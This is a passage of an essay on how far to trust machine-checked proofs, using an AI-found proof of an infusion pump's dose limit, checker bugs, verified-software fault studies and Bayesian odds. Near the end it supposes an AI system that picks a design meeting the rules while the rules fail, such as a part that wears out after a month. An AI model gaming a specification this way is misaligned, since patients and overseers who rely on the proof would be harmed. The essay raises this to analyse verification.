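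Malmgren (2006), in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, objects that when you believe what someone tells you, the fact that they said it is part of your reason. If John tells you that it is raining and somebody asks what justifies your belief, you answer that John said so. If John instead shows you a proof of a theorem and you work through it, you justify your belief in the theorem by going through the proof, without mentioning John. You needed your senses in both cases, but only in the first does something you observed support the belief, and nobody can know what John said by reasoning alone.

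Burge could reply that your belief that John said it is raining merely causes your belief that it is raining, and is not your reason for it. Malmgren (2013), in *A Priori Testimony Revisited*, finds that a strange account of the hearer's mind, because the first belief is a good reason for the second and makes you hold it. Malmgren adds that Burge's theory would give people some a priori warrant for believing that Bettie likes chocolate cake, just because somebody told them.

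The engineer can ask herself Malmgren's question. She can justify her belief in the four-line toy theorem about the lockout by reciting the four lines, but for the dose limit she can only answer that the checker accepted the file. That is a report of what happened on a particular computer on a particular day, so her belief in the dose limit is empirical.

By 2011 Burge had given up the claim about testimony and considered it a large mistake, though not because of Malmgren's argument. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he decided that warrant from testimony is always at least slightly empirical, because a hearer first has to perceive the words. The same reasoning seems to apply to reading the word "proved" on a screen. But he kept the more useful half of his view, that a hearer may believe what she is told without first proving that the speaker is reliable. *Testimony and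 A Priori Knowledge* (2012) also rejects the analogy between testimony and memory but keeps a revised form of Burge's theory.

Which of these labels is right can matter to a pump company, even though any belief about a physical pump is empirical. If Malmgren is right, facts about the check itself are part of the engineer's evidence, and she should find out what they are. Pelc (2014) lists such facts in *Why Do We Believe Theorems?*. He imagines journals that require a derivation with every paper. A technical assistant runs each derivation through a public checking program, and every accepted theorem gets a number that later authors can cite. A reader who sees the number should believe the theorem if five conditions hold: she believes the axioms, she trusts the rules of inference, the checking program is correct, the computer works, and the assistant is honest and didn't type in a false certificate.

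Pelc doubted that anyone could know such derivations to be feasible for many theorems, but the Fermat and Riemann proofs have since removed much of that doubt. The list still holds, and its last item is easy to forget. When a colleague tells the engineer that two checkers accepted the file, she is relying on the colleague as well as the checkers, and the colleague may have run an old version or checked last week's file. She can avoid relying on the colleague by running the check herself, but it is harder to avoid relying on the people who wrote and reviewed the checkers, which is ordinary trust in experts.

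### An opaque prover with a transparent checker

An AI model found the pump's proof, and nobody can follow how the model works. Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord argued in 2007 that this need not matter, because a believer has to trust only the checker. They thought the resulting knowledge can be a priori, although they found Burge's view of testimony implausible. They also allowed that someone can know a statement too long to grasp by describing it as whatever the accepted proof establishes. The engineer should not settle for that kind of knowledge, because she needs to know that the file proves the dose limit, and "whatever the file proves" might be the clock-hour version.

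Duede and Davey apply the argument to neural networks. They borrow Burge's example of a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. If the genius has always been right, you have good grounds to believe the next claim, but they are inductive, like your grounds for expecting the sun to rise. The same is true of a neural network. Suppose mathematicians train one to recognise which graphs need no more than four colours, and it never makes a mistake in testing. Its answers on new graphs still have only inductive support, because nobody can say what procedure it follows.

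They then attach a checker to the network. The network has to write out its proof in a formal language, and a program checks each line as a person would. If anyone can say at any moment which line the checker has reached and which rule it is applying, Duede and Davey call it *mathematically transparent*. They conclude that an accepted proof then gives a priori knowledge, even if the network is opaque and the proof is far too long to read. (Getting from "there is a correct proof" to the theorem takes the further step that Löb's theorem complicates.)

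This argument is more convincing about the AI model than about the checker, because a program can be transparent to some people and not to others. The engineer knows Lean's kernel only as a name in a manual. The few people who have studied its code can perhaps claim the knowledge that Duede and Davey describe, but she has to take their word for it, so Malmgren's objection applies again. Experts who can follow every step of a program can also miss what it fails to do, as they did with the part of a definition that the kernel skipped until July 2026.

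For the pump, it is better to use a checker that someone at the company could read in full. An engineer who has spent two weeks with a small checker knows the rules it applies and can explain what it is doing on line 15,000. She then relies less on testimony and more on her own understanding, though she still can't see the four million steps.

### The case against

Tanswell and Berg deny that a proof by an AI model can give proper mathematical justification, however reliable the model becomes. They compare it with the Miller–Rabin test, a standard test for prime numbers. Repeating the test can make the chance of a wrong answer smaller than the chance of a mistake in a typical published proof, yet mathematicians don't accept the result as a proof that a number is prime. So reliability can't be what makes something a proof. Tanswell and Berg discuss several other candidates, including Kenny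 Easwaran's idea that an expert must be able to become convinced just by considering each step.

One argument is that a model learns from a finite number of examples, which fit many different rules. The model may therefore have learned a rule that matches addition on every sum so far but gives a different answer on the next one. For instance, it might treat 2 + 2 as 4 except on the 1,389th line of a proof, where it treats it as 5. People could in principle diverge like this too, but they share a biology and a long record of agreeing with each other, and language models are already known to behave oddly.

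A model can write false statements, which is a good reason not to believe a result it merely announces, but not a reason to doubt a derivation that has been checked. If the pump's model writes 2 + 2 = 5 on line 1,389 of a proof, a working kernel rejects that line. The worry still applies only to the translation from English into the formal statement, which the kernel does not check.

Tanswell and Berg also argue that people are badly suited to checking a model's work. Cory Doctorow uses the term *reverse centaur* for an arrangement in which the machine does the creative part and a person watches for errors, like the driver of a car on autopilot. People lose concentration when errors are rare, so a better model makes the person's job harder. Mathematicians know where other mathematicians tend to go wrong, but a model's mistakes can be anywhere. Tanswell and Berg think that a proof assistant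 doesn't remove the need for human checking, since a model may translate an argument into something trivially valid or add an axiom, so somebody has to check the formal version.

They are right about the danger, but it applies to much less text than they suggest. The engineer has to read only the definitions, the dose limit and a short list of axioms, and she can test these against delivery schedules without relying on her own alertness. The danger would be serious if the company had an AI model write hundreds of formal statements a week and asked her to approve each one.

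Their most troubling point is about deliberate attacks. They ask whether anyone can imagine doubting Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes because somebody might have tampered with it. A reader of Euclid's proof has the whole argument in view, so there is nothing to tamper with, but the pump's engineer sees only an output, and a vendor with a contract at stake has a motive to interfere with whatever produces it. She can guard against tampering by running the check herself on her own machine, though a reader of Euclid never needed that protection.

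The mathematician Benjamin Friedman makes a simpler objection in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this basically an appeal to authority and says he doesn't know they are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists every step until the argument compels agreement; a kernel automates part of the sceptic's role.

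Friedman's standard is too strict as a definition of knowledge, because hardly anyone would then know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true. It is still a sensible ambition for a mathematician who wants to work with a result. Relying on a proof checker also differs from relying on an expert's intuition, because the engineer can repeat the check with a program from a different author. But Friedman correctly describes what she lacks. A human sceptic might have asked why the limit covers 60 minutes, or what happens when a nurse changes the syringe, whereas a kernel only tests whether each line follows from earlier ones.

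### Does a known checker error remove the right to rely on it?

On Burge's account, the engineer may rely on a checker as long as she has no reason to doubt it, but anyone who followed Lean in the summer of 2026 has several reasons for doubt.

If she knows that her version of the kernel contains the error behind the false Collatz proof, she is no longer justified in relying on that version. She would be justified again if she showed that the pump's file contains no definitions of the kind that trigger the error, but it is easier to update the kernel and check the file again.

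In Malmgren's example, Professor X tells you a theorem, and you believe it until Professor Y warns you that X is highly unreliable. Then you catch Y spreading lies to discredit X, so you can believe the theorem again. But your belief now depends on empirical evidence about Y. Likewise, after the update the engineer relies on a release note and on evidence that the fix works, so even someone who accepts Burge's original theory should agree that her warrant is no longer purely a priori.

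It is harder to say how someone relying on a proof checker should treat errors that nobody has found yet. People know that they sometimes misremember things, yet they are still entitled to rely on their memories. Someone who discovers that she regularly confuses dates should stop trusting her memory for dates, but she can still trust it for faces. Known errors in a checker's kernel can likewise be a reason to doubt some proofs more than others. Most of these errors needed a strange definition that an honest author would be unlikely to write, so they are only a weak reason to doubt the checker's result on an ordinary proof written by a person.

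The pump's proof is a different case. Burge ties entitlement to reliability in normal conditions, which for perception means the kind of environment in which the ability developed. Proof assistants developed among people who wanted their proofs to be right. An AI model that submits thousands of attempts until one passes creates a new environment, and it may come across strange definitions that people avoid. The engineer therefore shouldn't trust the proof by default. She needs positive evidence, such as acceptance by an up-to-date kernel and by a checker with separately written code. Even then, as Graham notes about warrant in general, a warranted belief can be false, so the pump could still give a patient an overdose.

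### What understanding adds

Many mathematicians who disliked Appel and Haken's proof didn't doubt the theorem. According to *Proofs Versus Experiments*, some early critics objected that the proof seemed to lack structure and elegance. In a passage quoted by the forum user jasonhong, William Thurston thought the controversy had little to do with doubt and reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof".

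DeMillo and colleagues thought understanding and belief develop together. In their account, mathematicians come to believe a theorem because people read, referee, publish and discuss it, put it in their own words, generalise it, use it and connect it with other theorems. They doubted this would ever happen to a proof about a program. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code and returns hours later to find the message "VERIFIED", followed by a 20,000-line proof. They thought nobody would discuss such a proof over dinner, because the theorem is about one messy program and interests only its programmer.

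"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" was right about the pump's proof, which is 200 times as long and no more interesting. But it underestimated how much of the social process could apply to the tools. Many people have read, used and attacked Lean's kernel and library, and their scrutiny is good reason to believe what Lean accepts, though it doesn't help anyone understand why this pump keeps to its limit.

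An example from May 2026 shows what people can do with a machine's proof when they read it. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives almost 2n pairs. Suitably rescaled grids do slightly better, and most experts expected the best possible number to grow only a little faster than n. On 20 May OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had found arrangements that beat the grids by a fixed power of n. As Kallel and El Louadi recount, Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom, Timothy Gowers, Daniel Litt and Will Sawin published a "short, digested, human-verified version" the same day. They traced the main ideas to earlier work in other areas of mathematics. Sawin later supplied an explicit constant, and Gowers indicated that he would recommend the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*.

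Kallel and El Louadi contrast this with Connes's conjecture, where a Lean proof came out without such a digest and the dispute continued for weeks. Two cases can't show that the digest made the difference, especially since the five must have had the proof before the announcement and unit distances are easier to explain than von Neumann algebras. But the digest told readers where the idea came from and gave Sawin something to improve, which a checker's verdict doesn't do.

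The pump company needs to understand the proof when somebody changes the design. Suppose the control code stops the motor once the past hour's total reaches 9.9 ml. The code reads the total once a second, the motor takes up to two seconds to stop, and the motor never delivers more than 2 ml a minute. In the worst case, the total passes 9.9 ml just after a reading, and the motor runs for another three seconds. That adds 3/60 × 2 = 0.1 ml, bringing the total to exactly 10 ml.

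Suppose the purchasing department finds a cheaper motor that can deliver 3 ml a minute. An engineer who knows the argument sees at once that the extra volume rises to 0.15 ml and the total to 10.05 ml, and that stopping the motor at 9.85 ml would solve the problem. She also knows that a new screen or a louder alarm would make no difference. An engineer who knows only that a proof exists can't work out from that how the new motor affects the conclusion. She can run the proof search again, but she would learn very little if it failed.

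DeMillo and colleagues tell how Jim Morris put a fast text-searching algorithm, which he had proved correct, into a text editor at Berkeley. A programmer who didn't understand it later replaced it with a much slower one. In a text editor, the only harm is a longer wait, but someone who maintains a pump's software might remove a line of code that looks redundant even though the whole proof depends on it.

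The company can recover some of this understanding without reading the file. It can run the proof-search program with one assumption removed at a time and see which proofs still succeed. Better still, it can request a more general theorem, that V(t + 60) − V(t) ≤ 9.9 + r/20, where r is the motor's highest rate in ml a minute. Readers can see from this inequality how the motor affects the limit, and a checker can confirm the theorem. DeMillo and colleagues listed generalising among the things that mathematicians do with theorems they come to believe.

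### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptographers have precisely defined the difference between knowing that a proof exists and having the proof. In a *zero-knowledge proof*, one side convinces the other that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

Suppose the vendor claims that two huge wiring diagrams are identical except for their component names. The vendor knows which renaming turns one into the other but wants to keep it secret. The vendor and a verifier proceed in rounds.

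1. The vendor takes one of the diagrams, renames its components at random and shows the engineer the result.
2. The engineer tosses a coin to choose one of the two original diagrams.
3. The vendor shows how to rename the chosen original to get the new diagram.

If the originals are the same, the vendor can always do this. If they differ, the new diagram matches at most one of them, so the vendor fails at least half the time. The chance that a false claim survives k rounds is therefore at most (1/2)^k, which is less than one in a million after 20 rounds and less than one in a trillion after 40. These figures hold only if the vendor cannot predict the coin.

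The engineer learns nothing about the secret, because she could have produced the same records alone by tossing the coin first and then renaming the diagram it selected.

In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that, if secure encryption is possible, every claim with a quickly checkable proof also has a zero-knowledge proof. One such claim is "There is a file of at most four million lines that this checker accepts as a derivation of the dose limit." So a vendor could convince the engineer that the derivation exists while keeping it secret. She could make the chance of being fooled as small as she likes.

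She should still ask for the file. The protocol is about one particular checker, and if that checker contains an error, she has learned only that it accepts some file. When the developers fix the error, she has no file to run through the corrected checker. Her record of the rounds won't convince the hospital, which knows that anyone could have made it up. She also can't find out which assumption about the motor the proof uses.

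### A logic in which knowing is weaker than having a proof

Artemov and Protopopescu's *Intuitionistic Epistemic Logic* (2016) uses zero-knowledge proofs as an example of knowledge without possession. It starts from intuitionistic logic, in which A counts as true only if there is a proof of it, and a proof of "A or B" has to be a proof of A or a proof of B. KA, or "A is known", means that somebody has verified that A has a proof, though the verification needn't produce that proof. The system adds three axioms.

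1. K(A → B) → (KA → KB). Knowledge carries over from known premises to what they are known to imply.
2. A → KA. If you have a proof, you can check it, and then you know A.
3. KA → ¬¬A. If A is known, then A can't be false.

In most theories of knowledge the third axiom would be KA → A, since nobody can know something false. In intuitionistic logic, that axiom would mean you could turn any verification of A into a proof of A. Artemov and Protopopescu reject it because an educated person knows that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but no method will turn that knowledge into a proof.

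A model with two stages shows that KA → A doesn't follow from the axioms. At the earlier stage the engineer has only a reliable report that A has a proof, and at the later stage she has the proof, so A holds only at the later stage. By the model's rules, KA holds at a stage if A holds at every stage where an audit could take place. Here that is only the later stage, so KA holds at both stages, even though A doesn't hold at the earlier one. ¬¬A does hold at the earlier stage, because the proof is still to come and nothing can rule it out.

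The difference between ¬¬A and A matters less for the dose limit itself. Whether any given window keeps to the limit can be calculated, so even intuitionistic arithmetic lets us infer "the limit holds" from "the limit can't fail". The engineer knows enough to conclude that the limit holds in the model, but she lacks the derivation.

With other claims, the engineer is missing more. Suppose the pump has a main lockout and a backup, and the vendor reports a proof that at least one of them would be enough on its own. The engineer can know this without knowing which one, because in this logic K(A or B) doesn't imply KA or KB. That would be enough to release the pump with both lockouts in place, but it wouldn't help a designer who wants to leave one out of a cheaper model. Even reading the proof file might not tell the designer which lockout to keep, because Lean's usual axioms go beyond intuitionistic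 logic and allow a proof of "A or B" that doesn't establish either one. The designer would have to name a lockout and ask for a proof that it is enough by itself.

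## From the theorem to the device: the assumptions the proof does not cover

Suppose the formal statement is right and two up-to-date checkers have accepted the derivation. The pump pushes out its drug with a motor that turns in small steps. In the model, each step delivers 0.01 ml, and the program has proved that the control code never commands more than 1,000 steps in any 60 minutes. The dose in the model therefore never exceeds 10 ml in that time, so the dose limit holds there.

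Then a part wears down in one hospital's pump, and each step delivers 0.012 ml. The control code still stops the motor after 1,000 steps, so the patient gets 12 ml. The pump's log shows 10 ml, because the software only counts steps and multiplies by 0.01. The theorem is still true, because V(t) is a volume in the model, where parts don't wear.

### Fetzer's argument and the best reply

The philosopher James Fetzer thought that this gap defeats the idea of proving programs correct. In *Program verification* (1988) he distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which make a physical machine do something. A proof gives certainty only about abstract things, but a program running in a pump is part of a physical process, and people can learn how a physical process behaves only from experience. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of what the running program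 will do is "not even a theoretical possibility".

He was criticizing Tony Hoare, one of the founders of the field, who had written that people can in principle work out every consequence of executing a program in "any given environment" from its text alone. Hoare's claim therefore takes the environment as given, and the worn part belongs to the environment.

Ten researchers replied in *Editorial Process Verification*, a March 1989 letter, that nobody in the field had promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered that he had never called verification useless. He objected to pursuing it in the false belief that it can guarantee a program's performance. He also allowed for what he called relative verification, which applies to physical systems but is never conclusive. The two sides therefore hardly disagree about the pump, since neither thinks the theorem rules out 12 ml.

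A better reply came later that year from the logician Jon Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. He accepts the limits that Fetzer describes but points out that all applied mathematics has them. A theorem about a model supports the conditional claim that if the model fits the real system closely enough, the system behaves as the theorem describes. Usually nobody can prove that the model fits, but people can collect evidence that it does. For the pump, the claim is that if each step delivers at most 0.01 ml, the motor makes only the steps that the code commands, and the other assumptions hold, then the patient gets at most 10 ml in any 60 minutes.

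This greatly weakens Fetzer's argument but doesn't refute it. The engineer still needs observations, though far fewer. Because of the proof, she can have somebody weigh the pump's output over 1,000 steps instead of testing the pump under every combination of settings, alarms and button presses.

In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) thinks the argument works only against someone who wants to abandon testing altogether. He also explains why testing can't replace the proof. An experienced motorist can predict after a short drive how a car will handle a steep hill, but software is more like a car that drives well and yet might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. The pump's motor is mostly like the ordinary car. If a step delivers 0.01 ml at 20 °C and at 30 °C, it will deliver about 0.01 ml at 25 °C. It therefore makes sense to prove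 properties of the code and measure the motor.

Barwise thought computers were easier to model than most physical things, because people built them and know how they work. He thought their users and surroundings were much harder to model. Suppose a nurse fits a syringe whose barrel has twice the cross-section of the one shown on the screen. Each step then delivers 0.02 ml and the patient gets 20 ml, even though no part is worn.

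### What "verified" meant for the Viper chip

Avra Cohn carried out the proofs for Viper, a microprocessor that Britain's Ministry of Defence designed for uses such as aircraft and nuclear power plants. Manufacturers were already selling Viper chips as verified. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn explains that her proofs connect two descriptions of the chip, a more abstract one of what it should do and a more detailed one of how it does it. Nobody can apply logic to the chip itself or to what its designers had in mind.

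Two of the descriptions of Viper contained minor errors that were not in the chips. The chips were already in production when the proofs began, and the factory seems to have worked from different design documents. An error could just as easily have been in the chips and missing from the descriptions. The pump company runs the same risk if its proof is about version 3.1 of the control code and the factory installs version 3.2.

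Cohn's first description of one part of the chip had two line names swapped. She derived plausible results from it for some time and found the mistake only by chance inspection.

The proofs also needed assumptions about normal use, for example that nobody resets the chip mid-instruction. These appear in the theorem as conditions, but Cohn warned that advertising can easily leave them out. This still happens. In March 2026, de Moura told his audience that an AI model had proved its Lean version of zlib correct "for every possible input", but the theorem on a later slide covers only data smaller than 2³⁰ bytes, about a gigabyte. Few users will mind that limit, but a theorem about a pump might cover only the first 49 days after somebody switches it on, because a 32-bit count of milliseconds then restarts from zero. A nurse would not learn about that condition from a brochure.

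### Where testers found the faults

If Fetzer and Cohn are right about where the weak points are, people who test verified software should find faults around the verified code and few inside it. The evidence so far fits this prediction well.

The earliest such study known to Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017) was by Yang and colleagues, who tested 11 C compilers. They generated random programs with their tool, Csmith, compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the results. They reported 325 faults, of which Fonseca and colleagues attribute 11 to CompCert, a compiler most of which its developers had proved correct.

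Six of the faults in CompCert silently produced wrong code. All six were in its unverified front end, which reads the source program. One made a program treat −1 as greater than a value that can only be 0 or 1. Two other faults came from the developers' model of the PowerPC processor, which left out the 16-bit limit on a number in one instruction, so CompCert produced numbers that didn't fit. This is the same kind of mistake as the pump's 0.01 ml. It did no harm because the developers had relied on the next tool in the chain to reject such numbers, and it did.

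Csmith found no faults in the verified optimisation stages, where every other compiler had some. After about six CPU-years of testing, the version then in development had not produced any wrong code.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of the same data consistent on several servers. They read the code and also ran it while a tool duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and made calls to the operating system fail. They found 16 faults:

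- 11 in the *shim layer*, the unverified code that connects the verified code to the network and the disk
- 3 in the verification tools
- 2 in the specifications

The researchers searched the verified systems specifically for mistakes in the protocols that keep servers in agreement, which are notoriously hard to get right, and found none. Of 555 reported faults sampled from four unverified systems, 12 were in these protocols. The researchers caution against comparing the total numbers of faults, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users.

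Most of the shim-layer faults came from wrong assumptions about the software's environment. Verdi's developers expected one read from the network to return a whole request, and the server crashed when a read returned only part of one. Chapar's algorithm needs a reliable network, but its servers sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate packets, so a repeated old update could overwrite a newer one. The pump could fail in a similar way if the control code sends "one step" to the motor's driver chip, the acknowledgement gets lost, and the code sends the command again. The motor would then make two steps while the code counted one.

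Another Verdi crash happened in code that a tool had generated from verified code. A recovering server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, and calculating what it had missed used up a part of memory that the proof didn't cover.

A fault in the tools can make them report "proved" for a false claim. When the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool failed to detect the error message and reported success for any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. The pump's engineer can test for this by changing the 10 ml in the formal statement to 5 ml and checking that the whole toolchain reports a failure.

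Three research prototypes are a small sample, and the proportions may be different for medical devices. But the code at the boundary was typically only a few hundred lines long, and a toolkit that Fonseca and colleagues built to test the unverified parts detects 13 of the 16 faults. A pump company that has only a month for testing should spend most of it on the boundary code.

The Lean version of zlib, called lean-zip, went through similar tests in spring 2026. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how the tester removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude wouldn't give up after seeing that the code was verified, and then had it attack the remaining code. After 105,823,818 runs, Claude had found no memory faults in the verified code and two faults outside the proofs.

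One bug was in the code that opens ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved anything. This code used the size stated in the archive's directory without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. 64-bit arithmetic wraps around to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so for n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 the sum came out as 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes, and the data the program read next could overwrite other memory. A fix was pending when the post appeared.

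*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) is too optimistic in anticipating AI-written software, compiled by a verified compiler, whose users need to trust only the specification and the proof checker. Users of lean-zip also had to trust the runtime, and no proof about code removes the need to trust the processor.

### What the developers of seL4 assume

seL4 is the core of an operating system, the part that controls access to memory and hardware. (Programmers call this a kernel too, but it has nothing to do with checking proofs.) Its developers have proved that the C code does what they specified and, for some processors, that the machine code does too, so there they no longer have to trust the compiler. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what is left. It includes about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines that start the system,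 the handling of the processor's caches, and hardware that works as the model predicts.

One listed assumption concerns devices that write to memory without going through the processor. If one of them misbehaves, it can overwrite the kernel, so the proof applies only when such devices are absent or behave correctly. A pump's wireless chip might be such a device, and it could change the step count even if the control code did everything right.

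More work could remove many of these assumptions, since other groups have verified assembly code and the low-level management of hardware. But the developers expect some assumptions about the physical world to remain whatever anyone proves, such as that no cosmic ray changes a bit in memory. They advise people who are worried about the proof to worry about the assumptions instead, because these are much more likely to cause trouble. Paulson asked Gerwin Klein, a colleague who works on seL4, what the team still tests. Klein's list included the code that the proof takes for granted, unverified configurations, timing, and whether the verified functions do what people expected.

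Newer projects publish similar lists. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes proofs that a program finishes normally, without memory errors, for every input under 64 MB. These proofs depend on a model of the processor and of Linux. The proofs in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) show that encryption code computes the right results if the software calling it meets certain conditions. They don't rule out an attacker learning secrets by, for example, measuring how long the code takes to run.

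*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) is about monitors, programs that watch a system and call a function when something goes wrong. The user supplies that function and must ensure that it behaves as the proof assumes. On a pump, that function would stop the motor, so the proof would assume that the step protecting the patient works. *SoK* (2026), a survey of verification for zero-knowledge proofs, warns that two verified results can rest on very different assumptions. An engineer choosing between two verified motor controllers should therefore compare their lists of assumptions first.

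### Proposals to make AI systems safe by proof

Some researchers want to use this method on AI systems. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that a powerful AI system should have to carry a proof that it meets stated requirements, and that hardware should not run it without one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), divides the task into three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that, according to the model, the system meets the specification.

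In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects that somebody would still have to show that the world model matches the world. Tegmark and Omohundro had suggested that DNA-synthesis machines should have to prove that what they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Another objection is that even a small AI model contains billions of numbers, far more than verification tools can usefully handle.

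The objection about world models seems right for systems that deal with people. The pump's engineers can list their assumptions about the world on one page. For an AI system that advises millions of users, the list would have to include how those users react, and nobody has a model of that nearly as good as "each step delivers 0.01 ml".

Supporters' better answer is that much of the proposal is about software and computer chips, which people already know how to model. They can also answer that engineers build bridges from imperfect models, that most of these bridges stand for a very long time, and that a proof could at least show that a design follows the engineers' rules. This answer is weaker because bridge rules depend partly on the people who follow them wanting the bridge to stand. An AI system that searched for the cheapest design within the rules might well find one for which the rules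 are wrong. If it designed the pump, it might choose a part that delivers exactly 0.01 ml when new but wears out in a month, and the proof would still be valid.

By 2026 the software part of the programme was moving fast. AI models were writing proofs about compression and encryption code, and *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports that a 7,800-line correctness proof for part of a compiler took about four days. None of these proofs is about how a large AI model will behave. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports such work but doesn't accept it as a substitute for research on AI safety, because ordinary software won't match machine learning at what machine learning does best.

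### The pump's list of assumptions

Before she signs the release, the engineer needs a list of assumptions like seL4's for the pump. She can start from the conditions in the theorem, but they may not be complete. If the vendor defined V(t) as the number of steps times 0.01, the assumption about the motor is in that definition, so it won't appear among the theorem's conditions or in Lean's list of axioms. She can ask the vendor to replace 0.01 with a variable d, the largest volume any step delivers, and to prove that V(t + 60) − V(t) ≤ 1,000d.

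This version shows that the pump has no room for wear, because 1,000d is at most 10 only if d is at most 0.01. If the code allowed 800 steps instead, the limit would hold for any d up to 0.0125, and the worn pump would deliver 9.6 ml. But a new pump could then deliver no more than 8 ml in 60 minutes, which may be too little for some patients.

Each assumption then needs a person to check it, a method for checking it, and an observation that would show it to be false once the pump is in use. For the 1,000-step version, the list might begin like this.

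| Assumption | Who checks it, and how | What would show it false in service |
|---|---|---|
| Each step delivers at most 0.01 ml | The test laboratory weighs the water from 1,000 steps, using new pumps and pumps at the end of their rated life | More than 10 g of water at a service |
| The motor makes one step per command | Electronics engineers delay, lose and repeat commands while a separate sensor counts the steps | The sensor's count is higher than the code's |
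| No drug flows while the motor is still | The test laboratory raises the syringe well above the outlet and weighs any leakage | The syringe empties while the step count stays the same |
| The pump's clock doesn't run fast | The test laboratory compares it with a reference clock in hot and cold rooms | The pump's clock gains on the hospital's |
| Only the control code changes the step count | A hardware reviewer lists every device that can write to memory | A second stored copy of the count differs from the first |
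| The machine code does what the proved source code does | Software engineers use a verified compiler or compare the pump with the model on recorded runs | A replayed log gives different step counts on the pump and in the model |
| The pump contains the version that the proof covers | The release manager compares digital fingerprints of the two | The fingerprints differ when the pump starts |
| The nurse fits the syringe shown on the screen | A usability team watches nurses set up the pump under time pressure | A syringe runs out earlier than the pump predicted |

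The observation also has to come early enough to prevent harm. Suppose wear adds at most 0.001 ml to each step per year. With the 800-step limit, a new pump would take at least two and a half years to reach 0.0125 ml per step, so a yearly weighing would catch the wear in time. With the 1,000-step limit, any wear allows a dose above the limit, and patients could receive too much for months before the next service. This maximum rate of wear is another assumption to list, and the service records will show whether any pump exceeds it.

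Nobody can prove that such a list is complete. The developers of seL4 admit that readers have to trust the team to have found all the necessary conditions in its treatment of virtual memory. Barwise thought that many faults in finished systems come from situations nobody foresaw, so the company should show the list to nurses and repair technicians, who have seen pumps fail in ways the designers haven't. It should also investigate any pump that delivers too much while every observation in the right-hand column looks normal, because that pump depends on an assumption missing from the list.

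## Putting a number on the remaining doubt

The engineer now has reasons to doubt the checker, the formal statement and the assumptions about the pump. With rough numbers, she can see which of these doubts is largest and how much another check would reduce it. The figures below are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

### The odds after a checker accepts a proof

Suppose the company tested the pump thoroughly before anyone looked for a proof, so the engineer was already 95% sure that the formal statement was true. Call this prior probability p. Let s be the chance that the program finds a genuine proof if the statement is true, and b the chance that the checker accepts a false derivation if the statement is false. Say s is 0.5 and b is 0.0001.

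Imagine a million cases like this one. The statement is true in 950,000 of them, and the program finds a genuine proof in half of those, or 475,000. It is false in the other 50,000, and the checker wrongly accepts a derivation in one in 10,000 of those, or five. The engineer knows only that the checker accepted something, so the odds that her statement is true are 475,000 to 5, or 95,000 to 1. In general, the odds are p·s to (1 − p)·b. (A true statement can also get through on a faulty proof, but this changes the figures very little.)

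Now suppose the same checker, with the same b, accepts a disproof of a famous conjecture. Experts have believed the conjecture for decades, so p, the prior probability that it is false, is only 0.001. A disproof would also be hard to find, so s is 0.01. In ten million such cases, the conjecture is false in 10,000, and the program finds a genuine disproof in 100 of them. It is true in the other 9,990,000, and the checker accepts a bogus disproof in 999 of those. About 9% of the accepted disproofs, 100 of 1,099, are therefore genuine.

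The checker is equally good in both cases, but one result is almost certainly right and the other is probably wrong. A one-in-10,000 chance of checker error therefore doesn't justify being 99.99% sure of whatever the checker accepts. When Lean accepted a disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026, a mathematician would have been right to suspect the checker first.

The proof multiplies the prior odds by s/b, which is 5,000 for the pump and 100 for the conjecture. The rest of the difference comes from what people knew beforehand. If the company had done no testing and the engineer had thought the limit as likely to fail as to hold, her odds after the proof would be 5,000 to 1 instead of 95,000 to 1.

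Researchers apply the same rule when a verifier filters an AI model's answers to many questions, with p as the share of the model's answers that are right. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) covers the case where the verifier accepts every right answer, and notes that a larger share of the accepted answers are wrong when the model is weaker. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) treats the more general version as an upper limit on the accuracy of the accepted answers.

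### How a long search changes the odds

The value of b depends on the search as well as the checker. Suppose the program makes a million attempts, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting a checker error that lets a false derivation through. The chance that at least one attempt does so is about 1,000,000 × 0.000000001, or 0.001. That is ten times the earlier value of b, so the odds for the pump fall to 9,500 to 1, and the probability that the disproof is genuine falls to about 1%.

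This calculation assumes that the extra attempts don't make the program more likely to find a genuine proof. If s also rose tenfold, the odds would stay the same. But b keeps growing with every attempt, while s can't rise above 1 and may stop rising much sooner, because the program either finds the proof early or lacks an idea that it needs.

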